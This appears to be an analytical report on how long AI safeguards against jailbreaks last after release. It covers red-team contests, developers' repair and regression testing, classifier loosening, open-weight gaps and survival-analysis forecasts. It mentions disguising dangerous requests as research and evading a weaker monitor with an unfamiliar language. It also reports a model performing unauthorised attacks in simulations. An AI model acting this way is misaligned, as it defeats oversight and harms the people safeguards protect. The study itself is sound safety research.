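| GPT-5.4 Mini | 87.11 | 82.93 | 82.68 | 92.37 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 91.49 | 74.73 | 76.08 | 91.68 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 92.37 | 77.58 | 81.13 | 93.18 |

All four scores fell in June and recovered by August, probably because the test changed, through new attacks or different scoring. Three companies are unlikely to have weakened and then repaired their models in the same months, and Qwen3.5-397B is an open-weight model whose parameters stay the same after release. F5 Labs nevertheless described June's results as a decline in the Qwen models. CalypsoAI, which started the leaderboard before F5 bought the company, once reported that a new set of 10,000 prompts had cut the average score by 12.5% across all the models it tested.

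A tester could avoid this confusion by scoring old and new attacks separately. The old set would show whether a model had changed, and the new set would show how well it handled recent techniques. F5 publishes only the combined score.

Gray Swan gets many of its new attacks from public contests. One contest, which ran from November 16 to 27, 2026, drew 4,508 people, who made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models. Overall, 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

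On Gray Swan's private tests, a single attempt got past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards 1.4% of the time for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological ones. An attacker can try repeatedly, and if attempts were independent, 24 of them would give an even chance of at least one success against the biological safeguards. Yet GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the models with no known public jailbreak claim.

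## How safeguards change after release

Most of the tests described so far treat a model as a fixed target, but developers keep changing their models and safeguards after release. OpenAI published the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* on May 4, 2026, for a fast model that handled everyday chats in ChatGPT. It updated the model later that month and again in June, then replaced it on August 6. By July, the card described a version two updates old. Developers change safeguards to fix weaknesses that attackers have found and to stop blocking harmless requests, so protection can become stronger or weaker.

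### From report to regression test

When somebody reports a jailbreak in GPT-5.6, OpenAI reproduces the attack, mitigates it and tests again. It has a rapid response team for this work and keeps running automated attacks after launch to find new jailbreaks itself.

OpenAI asks GPT-6 Astra's outside red-teamers to submit the whole record of an attack, not just a screenshot, so that its staff can repeat it. Repeating the attack shows whether it works reliably and how much of its skill the model keeps when jailbroken. For hacking, OpenAI screens each jailbreak on a small part of a benchmark called ExploitBench before running all of it.

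Staff can then fix the model, the classifiers around it or the written policy that the classifiers enforce. Classifiers are usually quicker to change than the model, because retraining a frontier model is slow and expensive. Piet and colleagues note that the safety training in deployed models is often months behind the latest attacks.

After the repair, OpenAI runs the same attack again. The best automated jailbreak of GPT-5.6 had a 0% success rate in that retest, but that result covers only that attack.

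A regression test checks whether later changes have brought back old vulnerabilities. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and found no material regressions. None of the old cyber jailbreaks led to a qualifying exploit on ExploitBench. Systematic variations on established attacks also failed, which is better evidence than the replays because a safeguard that recognised only the original wording would probably have let some variations through. However, OpenAI's searches for entirely new methods found jailbreaks before launch. OpenAI didn't publish how many old jailbreaks it replayed or what it counted as a material regression.

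### How long a repair takes

OpenAI does not say how long these steps take, but some dates set upper limits on the time. Four private organisations began testing GPT-5.6 on June 3, and OpenAI had mitigated all their findings by the launch on July 9, so no repair took more than 36 days. Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a new cyber classifier 19 days after the government's order, which included time for the government's own review. These limits are loose, and a developer may well fix a simple flaw within hours.

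Repair time can matter as much as the time it takes to find a jailbreak. Let m be the average time from one repair until attackers have their next working jailbreak, and r the average time from then until the developer closes it. If there is only one open jailbreak at a time, the share of time during which attackers have one is

r / (m + r).

If attackers take 30 days to find a new jailbreak after the last one is fixed, and each jailbreak works for five days, they have a working jailbreak 14% of the time. Doubling the time it takes to find one to 60 days reduces that to 8%, while fixing each one within a day reduces it to 3%. However, that day starts when attackers first have the jailbreak, which may be long before the developer hears of it. If a criminal keeps a jailbreak secret for two months, it makes little difference how quickly the developer fixes it once it is discovered.

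### Training a defence on one example

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers accept that some jailbreaks will succeed and focus on blocking each new kind quickly. The researchers tested this with six known attack methods on OpenAI's GPT-4o and two small open-weight models. A filter screened every incoming message.

The researchers gave the defence one successful example of each attack method. A language model then wrote 1,000 imitations per method, covering different harmful requests, and the researchers trained the filter on these and on harmless messages. They set the filter's threshold so that its refusal rate stayed about the same. The success rate of new attacks using the same methods fell by a factor of more than 240, and that of altered versions by a factor of more than 15.

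When the researchers trained the filter on the original examples alone, 12% of attacks still succeeded on average, compared with about 1.3% when they added the imitations.

The result for altered attacks is the better guide to real use, because an attacker who gets blocked will change the attack and try again. But Peng and colleagues chose the alterations themselves, and nobody adapted them to the retrained filter. They warned that attackers who knew how the defence worked might design attacks to evade it.

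How well rapid response works also depends on the kind of harm. It works best when the developer notices a jailbreak early and one bad answer can't do much damage. OpenAI believes that developing a biological weapon or carrying out a serious cyberattack would probably take repeated help from the model. If so, a developer has some time to react, although fixing the jailbreak doesn't undo what an attacker has already learned.

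Developers have since adopted much of this approach. The UK AI Security Institute partly credits faster repair of universal jailbreaks for the progress it measured up to 2025. In June, Anthropic repaired Fable 5 by training a classifier on a reported technique. The repair's success rate of over 99% is close to the 99.6% reduction that Peng and colleagues found for repeated attacks. They found a 93.6% reduction for altered attacks, for which Anthropic published no comparable figure. Retraining still falls short against unfamiliar kinds of attack, as Piet and colleagues found with their detector.

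### Loosening Fable 5's biology classifier

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, which inconvenienced people with ordinary questions about symptoms or lab results. On August 7, Anthropic announced a narrower biology classifier, which in the company's tests cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Fable 5 still blocks work in virology, toxicology and molecular design that could be used for either medicine or weapons.

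Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's "constitution", the written rules that separate permitted content from forbidden content. It consulted experts inside and outside the company, updated the training data to match the new rules, retrained the classifier and verified that it would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use requests. Anthropic did not say how many harmful requests the new classifier missed or how well it withstood jailbreaks. The company may have measured both, since it says that it requires its classifiers to resist jailbreaks.

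The change did not necessarily weaken protection. A classifier that gets better at telling harmless biology requests from dangerous ones can allow more requests without missing more attacks, and Anthropic says its classifier improved in this way. But Anthropic's diagram of the update also shows the classifier's boundary moving closer to dangerous requests, which leaves a smaller safety margin.

At launch, an attacker had to get past a classifier that blocked nearly everything to do with biology. Now it may be enough to make a dangerous request look like harmless biology, and Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers know how to disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. Anthropic also judged that Fable 5 could give such attackers significant help. The June tests can't show whether the improved classifier makes up for the smaller safety margin, so a new round of jailbreak tests would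 be needed to find out.

By August, Anthropic had also changed the model that answers blocked requests from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. Anthropic says Opus 5 is less capable in biology than Fable 5, but the tests at launch measured what a blocked user could get from Opus 4.8.

OpenAI also planned to loosen some safeguards after launch. GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of previous models. OpenAI said it was starting conservatively and would continue to reduce the effect on legitimate users. If a developer follows this policy, the safeguards it tested at launch may be stricter than the ones customers have six months later.

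### GPT-5.6 in July and August

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) covers an update that left two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol in use at once. ChatGPT Plus and Pro subscribers got the new version from August 6, while the coding tool Codex and ChatGPT Work continued to use the July version.

OpenAI repeated its main jailbreak test, again without the production classifiers. In both months it described Sol as comparable to recent predecessors, but it presented the results only as charts, so they don't support an exact comparison. OpenAI did publish numbers for how safely each version handled a set of difficult requests:

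| Requests | July version | August version |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, severe risk | 0.943 | 0.954 |
| Biology, dual use | 0.911 | 0.945 |
| Cybersecurity, from real use | 0.981 | 0.999 |
| Cybersecurity, synthetic | 0.998 | 0.982 |

A perfect score is 1. Three scores rose and one fell, but OpenAI published no margins of error. It described the biology results as on par with July's. OpenAI ran the August safety tests at the model's lowest reasoning settings, so a difference in settings may explain some of the changes.

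OpenAI released the August models with the safeguards it had developed for the July ones and referred readers to the July card for the monitoring system's performance. But in July, OpenAI had explained that it must train and tune some of its classifiers separately for each model, because they read the model's internal activity, which differs between models. OpenAI may have retuned them for August, but the published catch rates are from the July release and may not apply to the August models. AISI's reported jailbreak tests also predate the August update.

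In September, OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol and warned that scores for older models might come from versions updated after launch. In the biology table, however, Sol's scores match those of the July version. Astra scored 0.970 on dual-use requests, 5.9 percentage points above the July version of Sol but only 2.5 points above the August version in ChatGPT.

### When the test changes too

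A model's score can also change because the developer has changed the test. OpenAI warns that its policies, test questions and automated graders all evolve, and that readers should generally not compare scores from different system cards. GPT-5.5 Instant shows how much this matters. In August, OpenAI listed the model's May and June updates separately, so the column labelled simply "GPT-5.5 Instant" presumably describes the launch version. Its scores still differ from those in the launch card:

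| Category | Launch version, as reported in May | Launch version, as reported in August | May update | June update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.827 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.965 |
| Gore | 0.703 | 0.604 | 0.797 | 0.827 |
| Self-harm | 0.878 | 0.844 | 0.875 | 0.937 |
| Sexual content | 0.806 | 0.836 | 0.989 | 0.970 |

On the scores OpenAI reported together in August, the model had become slightly worse at avoiding hateful content, falling from 1.000 to 0.965, though that may be chance. Comparing the May card with the June update would instead show a large improvement, from 0.827 to 0.965. An older model, GPT-5.3 Instant, also rose from 0.904 to 1.000 on hate between the two documents, which suggests that the test had become easier. For gore, comparing the two documents would understate the improvement by almost half.

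A tester has to run the same test with the same grader on both versions of a model to find out whether a safeguard has decayed. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.5 Instant's updates, and most of the scores in the table improved between launch and June.

### Changes that nobody announces

Outsiders can't always tell that a developer has changed a model. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the two models behind ChatGPT at the time. By June, GPT-4 was less willing to answer sensitive questions, and its accuracy at telling whether a number was prime had fallen from 84% to 51%.

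GPT-4's lower score on prime numbers may reflect a change in how it followed instructions rather than a loss of mathematical ability. The June version no longer wrote out its reasoning when asked to. It also called nearly all of the 1,000 test numbers composite, and because half of them were prime, that alone gives a score of about 50%. A change in how a model follows instructions could in principle affect a safety score in the same way.

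Later work found changes in behaviour more closely related to safety. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) held 20-turn conversations in which a simulated user showed signs of delusion or believed in conspiracies. They tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same programming interface and under the same model name. The balance between harmful and helpful behaviour reversed between the two tests. The researchers used only 14 scenarios for each set-up, and their human graders agreed only moderately, so the size of the change is uncertain.

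Kirgis and colleagues also found that ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the programming interface as in the ordinary chat window, while ChatGPT-5 showed somewhat less through the programming interface than in the chat window. Most researchers test through the programming interface because it is easier to automate, so their results may not apply to the product the public uses, even on the day of the test.

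A model's answers also vary from one run to the next, which makes small changes hard to detect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that Chen and colleagues measured how often the same version answered a repeated question differently, and found rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. None of the drift studies reviewed in the paper reports the smallest change its method could reliably detect. Large changes, such as those Marshall and colleagues found in biology refusals within weeks, are less likely to be noise.

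Safeguards can also differ between users. OpenAI applies a stricter refusal boundary on GPT-6 Astra to accounts it considers higher risk, and says its enforcement thresholds will keep changing. A tester with a new account may therefore face different safeguards from a customer OpenAI has flagged.

### Open-weight models and the adaptation buffer

The repair cycle doesn't work for open-weight models, because the developer can't change copies that other people have downloaded. In the earlier formula, r never ends, because a working jailbreak keeps working on those copies. Attackers may not need a jailbreak, because they can remove the refusal training instead. The UK AI Security Institute cites work by Dmitrii Volkov that did this to Meta's Llama 3 in minutes.

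Safeguards on hosted models matter only until an open-weight model has the same dangerous skill, because attackers can then use that model instead. AISI argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models can still give defenders time, which it calls an "adaptation buffer". The buffer begins when defenders know of or anticipate a capability, and ends when malicious users can use it in practice. In the meantime, software companies can repair flaws and governments can strengthen their defences.

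Late in 2025, AISI estimated that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones. Four months is how long open models took to match closed ones on an index of general benchmarks. Eight months comes from tests of how long a task models can complete, and AISI treats it as an upper bound. AISI suggests the two figures may differ because developers of open models optimise more for well-known benchmarks, or because their models are weaker at long tasks. Serious cyberattacks are long tasks, so eight months may be the better estimate of the gap in that area.

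If the gap has stayed the same, open models should match Fable 5, released on June 9, 2026, between October 2026 and February 2027, and GPT-5.6 Sol between November 2026 and March 2027. These dates are rough because the gap was narrowing until January 2025, and how it has changed since depends on the test. General benchmarks are also an imperfect measure of any one dangerous skill. AISI reports early evidence that leaving harmful material out of a model's training data can keep it from learning some dangerous skills, so open models could lag further behind in biology if their developers did this.

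For a given skill, the buffer lasts until attackers get a practical jailbreak for the guarded model or an equally capable open model appears, whichever comes first. If an equally capable open model appears eight months after release, safeguards that would have held for two years protect that skill for little longer than safeguards that hold for eight months. The longer-lasting safeguards still have some value after that, because running a large open model takes money and technical skill that many would-be attackers lack. In this example, a universal jailbreak found in the first few weeks would take away most of the time defenders were counting on, while one found after a year might make little difference.

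## Whether pre-release scores predict how long a model holds

The jailbreak scores in a system card come from tests run before release, but customers want to know how well the safeguards will work in the months afterwards. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a study of whether the scores predict how long safeguards last. There are only scattered comparisons, most of them between two or three models.

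### What a proper study would need

To test whether pre-release scores predict how long a model holds, a researcher would need a few dozen models scored on the same test before release. Later scores wouldn't work, because the developer may already have patched the model against the attacks that broke it. The researcher would also need to use the same measure of how long each model held, such as the number of days until the first confirmed universal jailbreak, and treat unbroken models as censored.

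The study would have to control for how many people tried to attack each model, which could distort the result in either direction. Famous models attract the most attackers and often get the most safety work before release, so high scores could go with short survival times even if the scores measured real strength. But developers also restrict access to the models they consider most dangerous, which tend to have the strongest safeguards. High scores would then go with long survival times partly because few people could attack those models.

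Developers also choose when to release a model. Axios reported that OpenAI slowed GPT-6 Astra's release to add safety testing after deciding that the model's hacking skills might reach the company's "critical" threshold. If companies hold models back until their scores look good, few models with poor scores reach the public, which makes it harder to tell whether scores predict how long a model holds.

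Companies probably have some of the missing data. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a list of evidence that OpenAI might use to judge its safeguards, including how common jailbreaks were in past deployments, though OpenAI doesn't commit to using this evidence. Dated records of those jailbreaks would reveal many failures that never became public, but not the ones that monitoring missed.

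### Counting correctly ordered pairs

The usual measure for this kind of study is the concordance index, which is the share of model pairs that the score puts in the right order. Here are four invented models:

| Model | Pre-release score | Days until broken |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 40 |
| B | 90 | 60 |
| C | 80 | 10 |
| D | 60 | 2 |

Four models make six pairs. In five of them, the model with the higher score lasted longer. The exception is the pair A and B, where A scored higher but B lasted 20 days longer. The index is 5/6, or 0.83. An index of 1 would mean that the score ranked every pair correctly, random guessing would average 0.5, and anything below 0.5 would mean that models with higher scores tended to last less time.

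Censoring reduces the number of usable pairs. Suppose A had been released only 40 days before the study ended and was still unbroken. Nobody would know whether it would outlast B's 60 days, so the researcher would have to drop that pair. The index would rise to 5/5, even though the score was no better a predictor.

Small samples can also mislead. With four models, a score unrelated to durability would still order at least five of the six pairs correctly one time in six. Eight prominent releases have a dated jailbreak claim, which makes 28 pairs. An unrelated score would order 22 or more of those correctly about 3% of the time, so a researcher would want at least 22 correct before ruling out luck.

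The index also ignores the size of the differences, so even with a perfect index, customers might not know whether ten extra points on the score meant another day of protection or another year.

### GPT-5's red-teaming hours and benchmark score

GPT-5 is the usual example of a well-tested model that was jailbroken quickly. OpenAI put it through about 5,000 hours of red-teaming, and three groups reported jailbreaks within a day of its release. There was little reason to expect the hours to predict how long the model would resist jailbreaks, because they measure the testers' effort rather than what they found, and a long campaign can still leave many weaknesses open.

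GPT-5's score on StrongReject, an academic jailbreak benchmark, was a somewhat better predictor. According to SC Media, the score was comparable to those of two earlier OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4o. Someone claimed a jailbreak of GPT-4o within hours of its release, and GPT-5 lasted about as long. But two models with similar scores and similar times can't show whether the benchmark would identify a model that lasts longer.

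OpenAI also reported that GPT-5 was safer than o3 on malicious prompts, and credited a new training method called safe completion. Anyone relying on that result would have expected GPT-5 to hold for longer than its predecessors. A system card contains dozens of numbers, so people can nearly always find one that matches the outcome afterward. For a proper study, researchers would have to choose the score in advance.

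### What followed GPT-6 Astra's 91.5%

GPT-6 Astra had a much larger improvement to report. On September 1, 2026, two days before the release, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card later gave refusal rates for five models on the same kind of test:

| Category | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
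|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3% | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

OpenAI's test exaggerates the gap between old and new models. Automated attackers wrote the prompts specifically to jailbreak earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do badly. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, compared this to letting Astra "move last". OpenAI made the test somewhat fairer by taking half the prompts from an attacker not used in Astra's training. All five models were tested without their production safeguards, so the low scores don't mean that customers could easily get dangerous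 biology help from GPT-5.6 Sol.

There is no known dated public claim of a jailbreak from Astra's first 93 days. One would expect this if the score predicted durability, but the restrictions in Astra's first days and the general shortage of reports about recent models could also explain it.

The table allows a very small concordance test. GPT-5.5 had its first dated claim after 53 days, while GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra have each gone longer without one. That gives two usable pairs, because nobody can yet tell which of the two unbroken models will last longer. Every category correctly puts Astra above GPT-5.5. For GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the cybersecurity score and the severe violence score give the right order, and the other three give the wrong one. The index is therefore 1.0 or 0.5 depending on the category. (The scores for the two older models also date from after their release, which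 a proper study wouldn't allow.)

One outside result does cover Astra with its safeguards on. OpenAI reports that SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that Astra refused 82.9% of the biology requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra answered 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99% for Sol. This supports the claim that Astra was better protected at launch but doesn't show how long the protection would last.

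A different safety score for Astra held up less well when a similar trait was tested again. OpenAI tested whether its models would attack the security systems around a hacking exercise instead of solving the exercise. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of tests and Astra in none. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did in simulated cyber evaluations, with Astra's cyber classifiers switched off. Both tests concern the model's own conduct rather than jailbreaks, and they used different scenarios, but they ranked the two models in opposite orders. A score that fails to carry over to another test done before release may well fail to carry over to months of public use.

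### How a big gap in scores can become a small gap in time

OpenAI also ran an adaptive test that comes closer to measuring durability. Attackers could react to the model's answers over several turns, and the model succeeded at a budget of *n* attempts only if it gave no unsafe help in any of them. This produces a survival curve measured in attempts instead of days. Astra did better than earlier models on the chart OpenAI published. Mowshowitz pointed out that Astra's worst-case success rate was still far from 100%, and expected determined attackers to get through, though outside monitoring might catch them.

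A simple calculation shows why this matters. If a model refuses each attack with probability *r* and the attempts are independent, then

P(no success in *n* attempts) = *r*ⁿ.

For Astra's cybersecurity score, *r* is 0.915, and the probability that the model resists every attempt falls to about 0.49 after eight attempts. For GPT-5.6 Sol, *r* is 0.59, and the probability is about 0.35 after two. An attacker with enough equally good prompts would therefore need about eight tries for an even chance of jailbreaking Astra and one or two for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anyone could make eight tries in an afternoon, so the two models might be jailbroken on the same day even though their scores differ by more than 30 percentage points.

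Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that resists one prompt tends to resist similar ones. The classifiers in the deployed product would also stop many attacks, and OpenAI might ban the account. The true numbers are therefore higher for both models. Even so, a refusal rate has to be extremely close to 100% to protect a model for long against people who can keep trying.

### Newer and smarter models

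The UK AI Security Institute tested whether more capable models are harder to break, as buyers might assume when they lack a good safety score. Using data from a public attack contest it ran with Gray Swan, it compared each model's score on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, with how often a selection of the contest's attacks succeeded against that model.

Capability and robustness were only weakly related, with an R² of 0.097 (a correlation of 0.31). Differences in capability therefore account for about 10% of the variation in robustness. If both measures followed a normal distribution, ranking models by capability would put about 60% of pairs in the right order of robustness, slightly more than the 50% expected by chance.

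Davies described the trend as positive but small. Greater capability can even make a model easier to attack. For example, an attacker might use a language or code that the model can interpret but the weaker system monitoring it cannot.

These 2025 figures concern attacks on AI agents, and the relationship may have changed since. They also measure robustness at only one point in time. If capability barely predicts that, it is unlikely to help much in predicting how long a model will keep resisting attacks.

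### Predicting the score itself

*Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) describes a method that predicts a new model's attack success rate well without running a full test. The study used 2,622 prompts and models from 24 providers, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and many small open models.

The method compares a new model with models that somebody has already tested:

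1. Send every model the same small set of questions.
2. Turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. Measure how far apart the models' answers are, and place the models on a map (with eight dimensions in the main version) so that models that answer alike are close together.
4. Estimate the new model's attack success rate from the known rates of its neighbours on the map.
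5. Combine this estimate with the success rate on the few questions the new model has actually answered.

With one question, the combined estimate relied mostly on the map and gave the new model's own result 17% of the weight. That weight rose to 84% with 50 questions.

Helm and colleagues repeatedly used 50 models to predict which of 29 others were in the most vulnerable quarter. On a scale where random guessing gets about 0.25 and a perfect result is 1, the method scored 0.84 with ten questions and 0.94 with 50, which is about 2% of the full set. With 50 questions, the map added very little because the direct answers already give a good estimate, so it is mainly useful for the first few questions. Harmless questions worked about as well as the typical harmful category.

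Helm and colleagues' method could save testers a lot of money, but it estimates the success rate on another static test made up of single messages and has no measure of time. They also divided the models at random instead of by date, so the method could use newer models to predict results for older ones. Someone forecasting durability has only past data and has to allow for attacks that don't exist yet.

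Predicting a model's survival time from the method's estimate would also require evidence that models with higher attack success rates fail sooner, and nobody has tested whether they do.

Another of the paper's experiments suggests that even a well-measured score may not apply across different uses of the same model. Helm and colleagues gave one small Google model 100 different sets of standing instructions, the kind a business writes when it builds a product on a model. The attack success rate ranged from 22% to 80%, so a single score for the model would have badly misled many businesses using it.

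### Why a good score may not mean a long life

Some scores are wrong to begin with. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) examined small AI graders that testers use to decide whether an attack worked. Some agreed with a leading model on nearly four fifths of answers but still under-reported successful jailbreaks by a factor of more than 20, because they classified compliant answers as evasive. Since most answers in such tests are refusals, a grader can miss nearly every success and still look accurate overall.

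*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compared five safety benchmarks and concluded that their scores depend on the testing procedure as well as the model. If two companies use different procedures, a ranking of their models by published scores may mostly reflect the differences in procedure.

A score can also be good at detecting harmful intent but bad at predicting which jailbreaks will succeed. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) studied such a score, taken from a model's internal activity as it reads a prompt. Successful jailbreaks tended to score as less harmful than failed ones, which would give the score a concordance index below 0.5 for the attacks that matter most. This isn't very surprising, since many jailbreaks work by making a dangerous request look innocent. The paper treats detecting intent, predicting outcomes and supporting a reliable blocking threshold as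 separate claims that each need their own evidence. Showing that a threshold will last takes further evidence, because it has to keep working as attackers change their methods.

Static tests are especially poor predictors of how long a model will hold, because real attackers can adapt. Developers can also train on published prompts, which raises the score without making the model more robust, as *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) notes.

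Scores and public claims also tend to cover different topics, as Davies pointed out. FAR.AI's leaderboard, for instance, leaves out hate, self-harm and non-violent crime, so a model could rank first on it and someone could still post a screenshot of it failing on one of those topics within hours of release.

Finally, the time to a first public claim varies too little for even a perfect measure of safeguard strength to predict it well. For five of the eight releases with dated claims, the first claim came within about two days of release. Ten of the 28 pairs therefore differ by two days at most, a gap that may depend on little more than when a particular hacker started work. The other 18 pairs all involve Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5.5, whose longer times may be due to late reporting.

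### Do effort and cost predict any better?

Defenders of pre-release testing can reply that refusal rates are the wrong scores to use. Measures of effort and cost do separate models clearly, and the cost differences FAR.AI found between models are far too large to be grader noise.

The release record gives this reply only weak support. FAR.AI found Grok 4.5 the cheapest to break, then Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied as the most expensive. There are no dated claims for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, but their predecessors can stand in for them: Grok 4 lasted two days and Gemini 3 Pro about two weeks. GPT-5.6 Sol has lasted longer than either, so the order of these three matches FAR.AI's ranking.

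Fable 5 doesn't fit the pattern. Based on cost, it should have outlasted both Grok and Gemini, but Pliny claimed a jailbreak within a day or two. By that claim, Fable 5 held for less time than Gemini, and its time is too close to Grok's to say which lasted longer. Anthropic disputes the claim, and without it the three models would rank exactly as their costs predicted. But three models would fall into a predicted order by chance one time in six, and two of these three times belong to older models. FAR.AI also ran its tests about three weeks or more after Fable 5's release, so that model's cost wasn't a pre-release score.

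The time AISI spent looking for a universal jailbreak is no better at predicting how long a model holds. AISI found one for GPT-5.5 in six hours but had none for Fable 5 after more than two days. The first public claims came in the opposite order, after 53 days for GPT-5.5 and a day or two for Fable 5. This is weak evidence because it covers only one pair of models, and AISI has warned against using its Fable 5 times to compare models.

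Even a perfect measure of the effort needed to break a safeguard might look useless on this record, because many attackers working at once shrink the differences in how long safeguards last. Suppose that skilled attackers together spend 100 hours a day on a famous new model. A safeguard that takes ten minutes of work to break would last about two and a half minutes, and one that takes seven hours would last about an hour and 40 minutes. Both would fall on launch day, although one takes about 40 times as much work to break. A safeguard that needs 1,000 hours would last ten days. Differences in effort therefore start to change the number of days a safeguard lasts only when breaking it takes hundreds of hours.

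Few safeguards have shown that kind of strength, and the evidence for those that have comes from bounties for a universal jailbreak in a heavily guarded domain. The effort needed to break a model before release ought to predict durability best there, because attackers can't avoid the strongest classifiers by choosing an easier topic. But no confirmed universal jailbreak in such a domain is publicly known for any of these models after release, so every survival time is censored and no two models can be ranked by how long they held. A break in a recent model would be the most informative, because researchers could immediately compare it with every older model that had lasted longer. This would be the case if someone confirmed one for GPT-6.2 Astra less than three weeks after its release.

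## Estimating a decay rate and forecasting with it

If nobody is known to have broken a model's safeguards, the model has no failure date, but the time it has lasted is still evidence about how quickly safeguards fail. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends with some patients still alive. Their methods, known as survival analysis, can be used to estimate a decay rate from a list of model releases and then to make a forecast based on that rate.

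### Survival, hazard and half-life

The survival function S(t) is the probability that a safeguard still stands t days after release. It starts at 1 and falls over time. The hazard rate h(t), measured here per day rather than per hour of effort, is the chance that a safeguard fails at time t given that it has lasted until then:

h(t) = −S′(t) / S(t),

where S′(t) is the slope of the survival curve. The half-life is the time at which S(t) reaches 0.5.

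If the hazard is constant, S(t) = exp(−ht) and the half-life is ln 2 / h, or about 0.69 / h. A safeguard with a constant hazard of 10% a day lasts ten days on average but has a half-life of about seven days, because a few safeguards that last much longer raise the average. If the hazard changes over time, the half-life is a poor guide to what happens later. For example, half the safeguards might fail in two days and the rest last a year.

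### Counting the releases that have not failed

The Kaplan–Meier method estimates the survival function without assuming a constant hazard. For each day with a failure, it divides the number of releases that got through the day by the number under observation when the day began. It then multiplies these fractions.

In an invented example of six releases, the safeguards fail in four, on days 1, 1, 2 and 5. The safeguards of the other two are still working when observation ends, on days 3 and 30.

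| Day | Under observation | What happens | Fraction surviving | Estimated survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | Two fail | 4/6 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 4 | One fails | 3/4 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 | Observation of one ends | – | 0.50 |
| 5 | 2 | One fails | 1/2 | 0.25 |
| 30 | 1 | Observation of one ends | – | 0.25 |

The release that left on day 3 counts towards the estimates for days 1 and 2 and then drops out. Simpler methods would distort the estimate of survival after day 5. Ignoring both unbroken releases would give zero, and treating both as permanently safe would give 0.33.

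The estimated half-life is two days, but this is imprecise because it is based on only six releases. An approximate 95% interval for survival after day 5 is 1% to 65%.

If the hazard is assumed to be constant, its estimate is the number of failures divided by the total days of observation, which is 4/42, or 9.5% a day. That implies a half-life of 7.3 days, more than three times the Kaplan–Meier figure. The two differ because three of the failures came within two days while one release lasted at least 30, and a constant hazard fits that pattern badly.

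Claude Fable 5, for example, left observation on day three. Kaplan–Meier assumes that such a release was as likely to fail later as those that stayed under observation, which is doubtful here. The bypass that prompted the government's order was not a confirmed universal jailbreak, so the model had not failed by that measure. But if governments withdraw the models that are closest to failing, treating the withdrawals as random makes safeguards look more durable than they are.

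Fable 5 also returned, with a new classifier. A researcher could resume counting its time in release on July 1 or treat the repaired model as a new release. Either choice is defensible if the researcher makes it before seeing which gives the better result.

### Turning attacker hours into days

When too few failures have occurred to estimate a hazard per day, one can estimate the time to failure from a test that measured effort. Participants in Anthropic's public demonstration of February 2025 found one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. If attackers together spend 500 hours a day on a similar system, the mean time to find one is 3,700/500 = 7.4 days, and with a constant hazard the median is 0.69 × 7.4 = 5.1 days.

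The figure of 500 hours a day is close to the effort in the demonstration itself. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people took part over seven days, and the total of 3,700 hours works out at about 530 a day. Nobody passed all eight levels until the sixth day. This fits the calculation but isn't an independent check, because the calculation uses the 3,700 hours from the same event.

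Both inputs are very uncertain. A single find in 3,700 hours gives a 90% interval of about 780 to 72,000 hours per find, and nobody has published how many hours attackers spend on a commercial model. The table gives the median wait for different combinations of the two.

| Hours per universal jailbreak | 50 attacker hours a day | 500 attacker hours a day | 5,000 attacker hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
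| 780 | 11 days | 1.1 days | 2.6 hours |
| 3,700 | 51 days | 5.1 days | 12 hours |
| 72,000 | 2.7 years | 100 days | 10 days |

Estimates range from a few hours to nearly three years, so the 5.1-day figure only illustrates the method and is not a forecast for any particular model.

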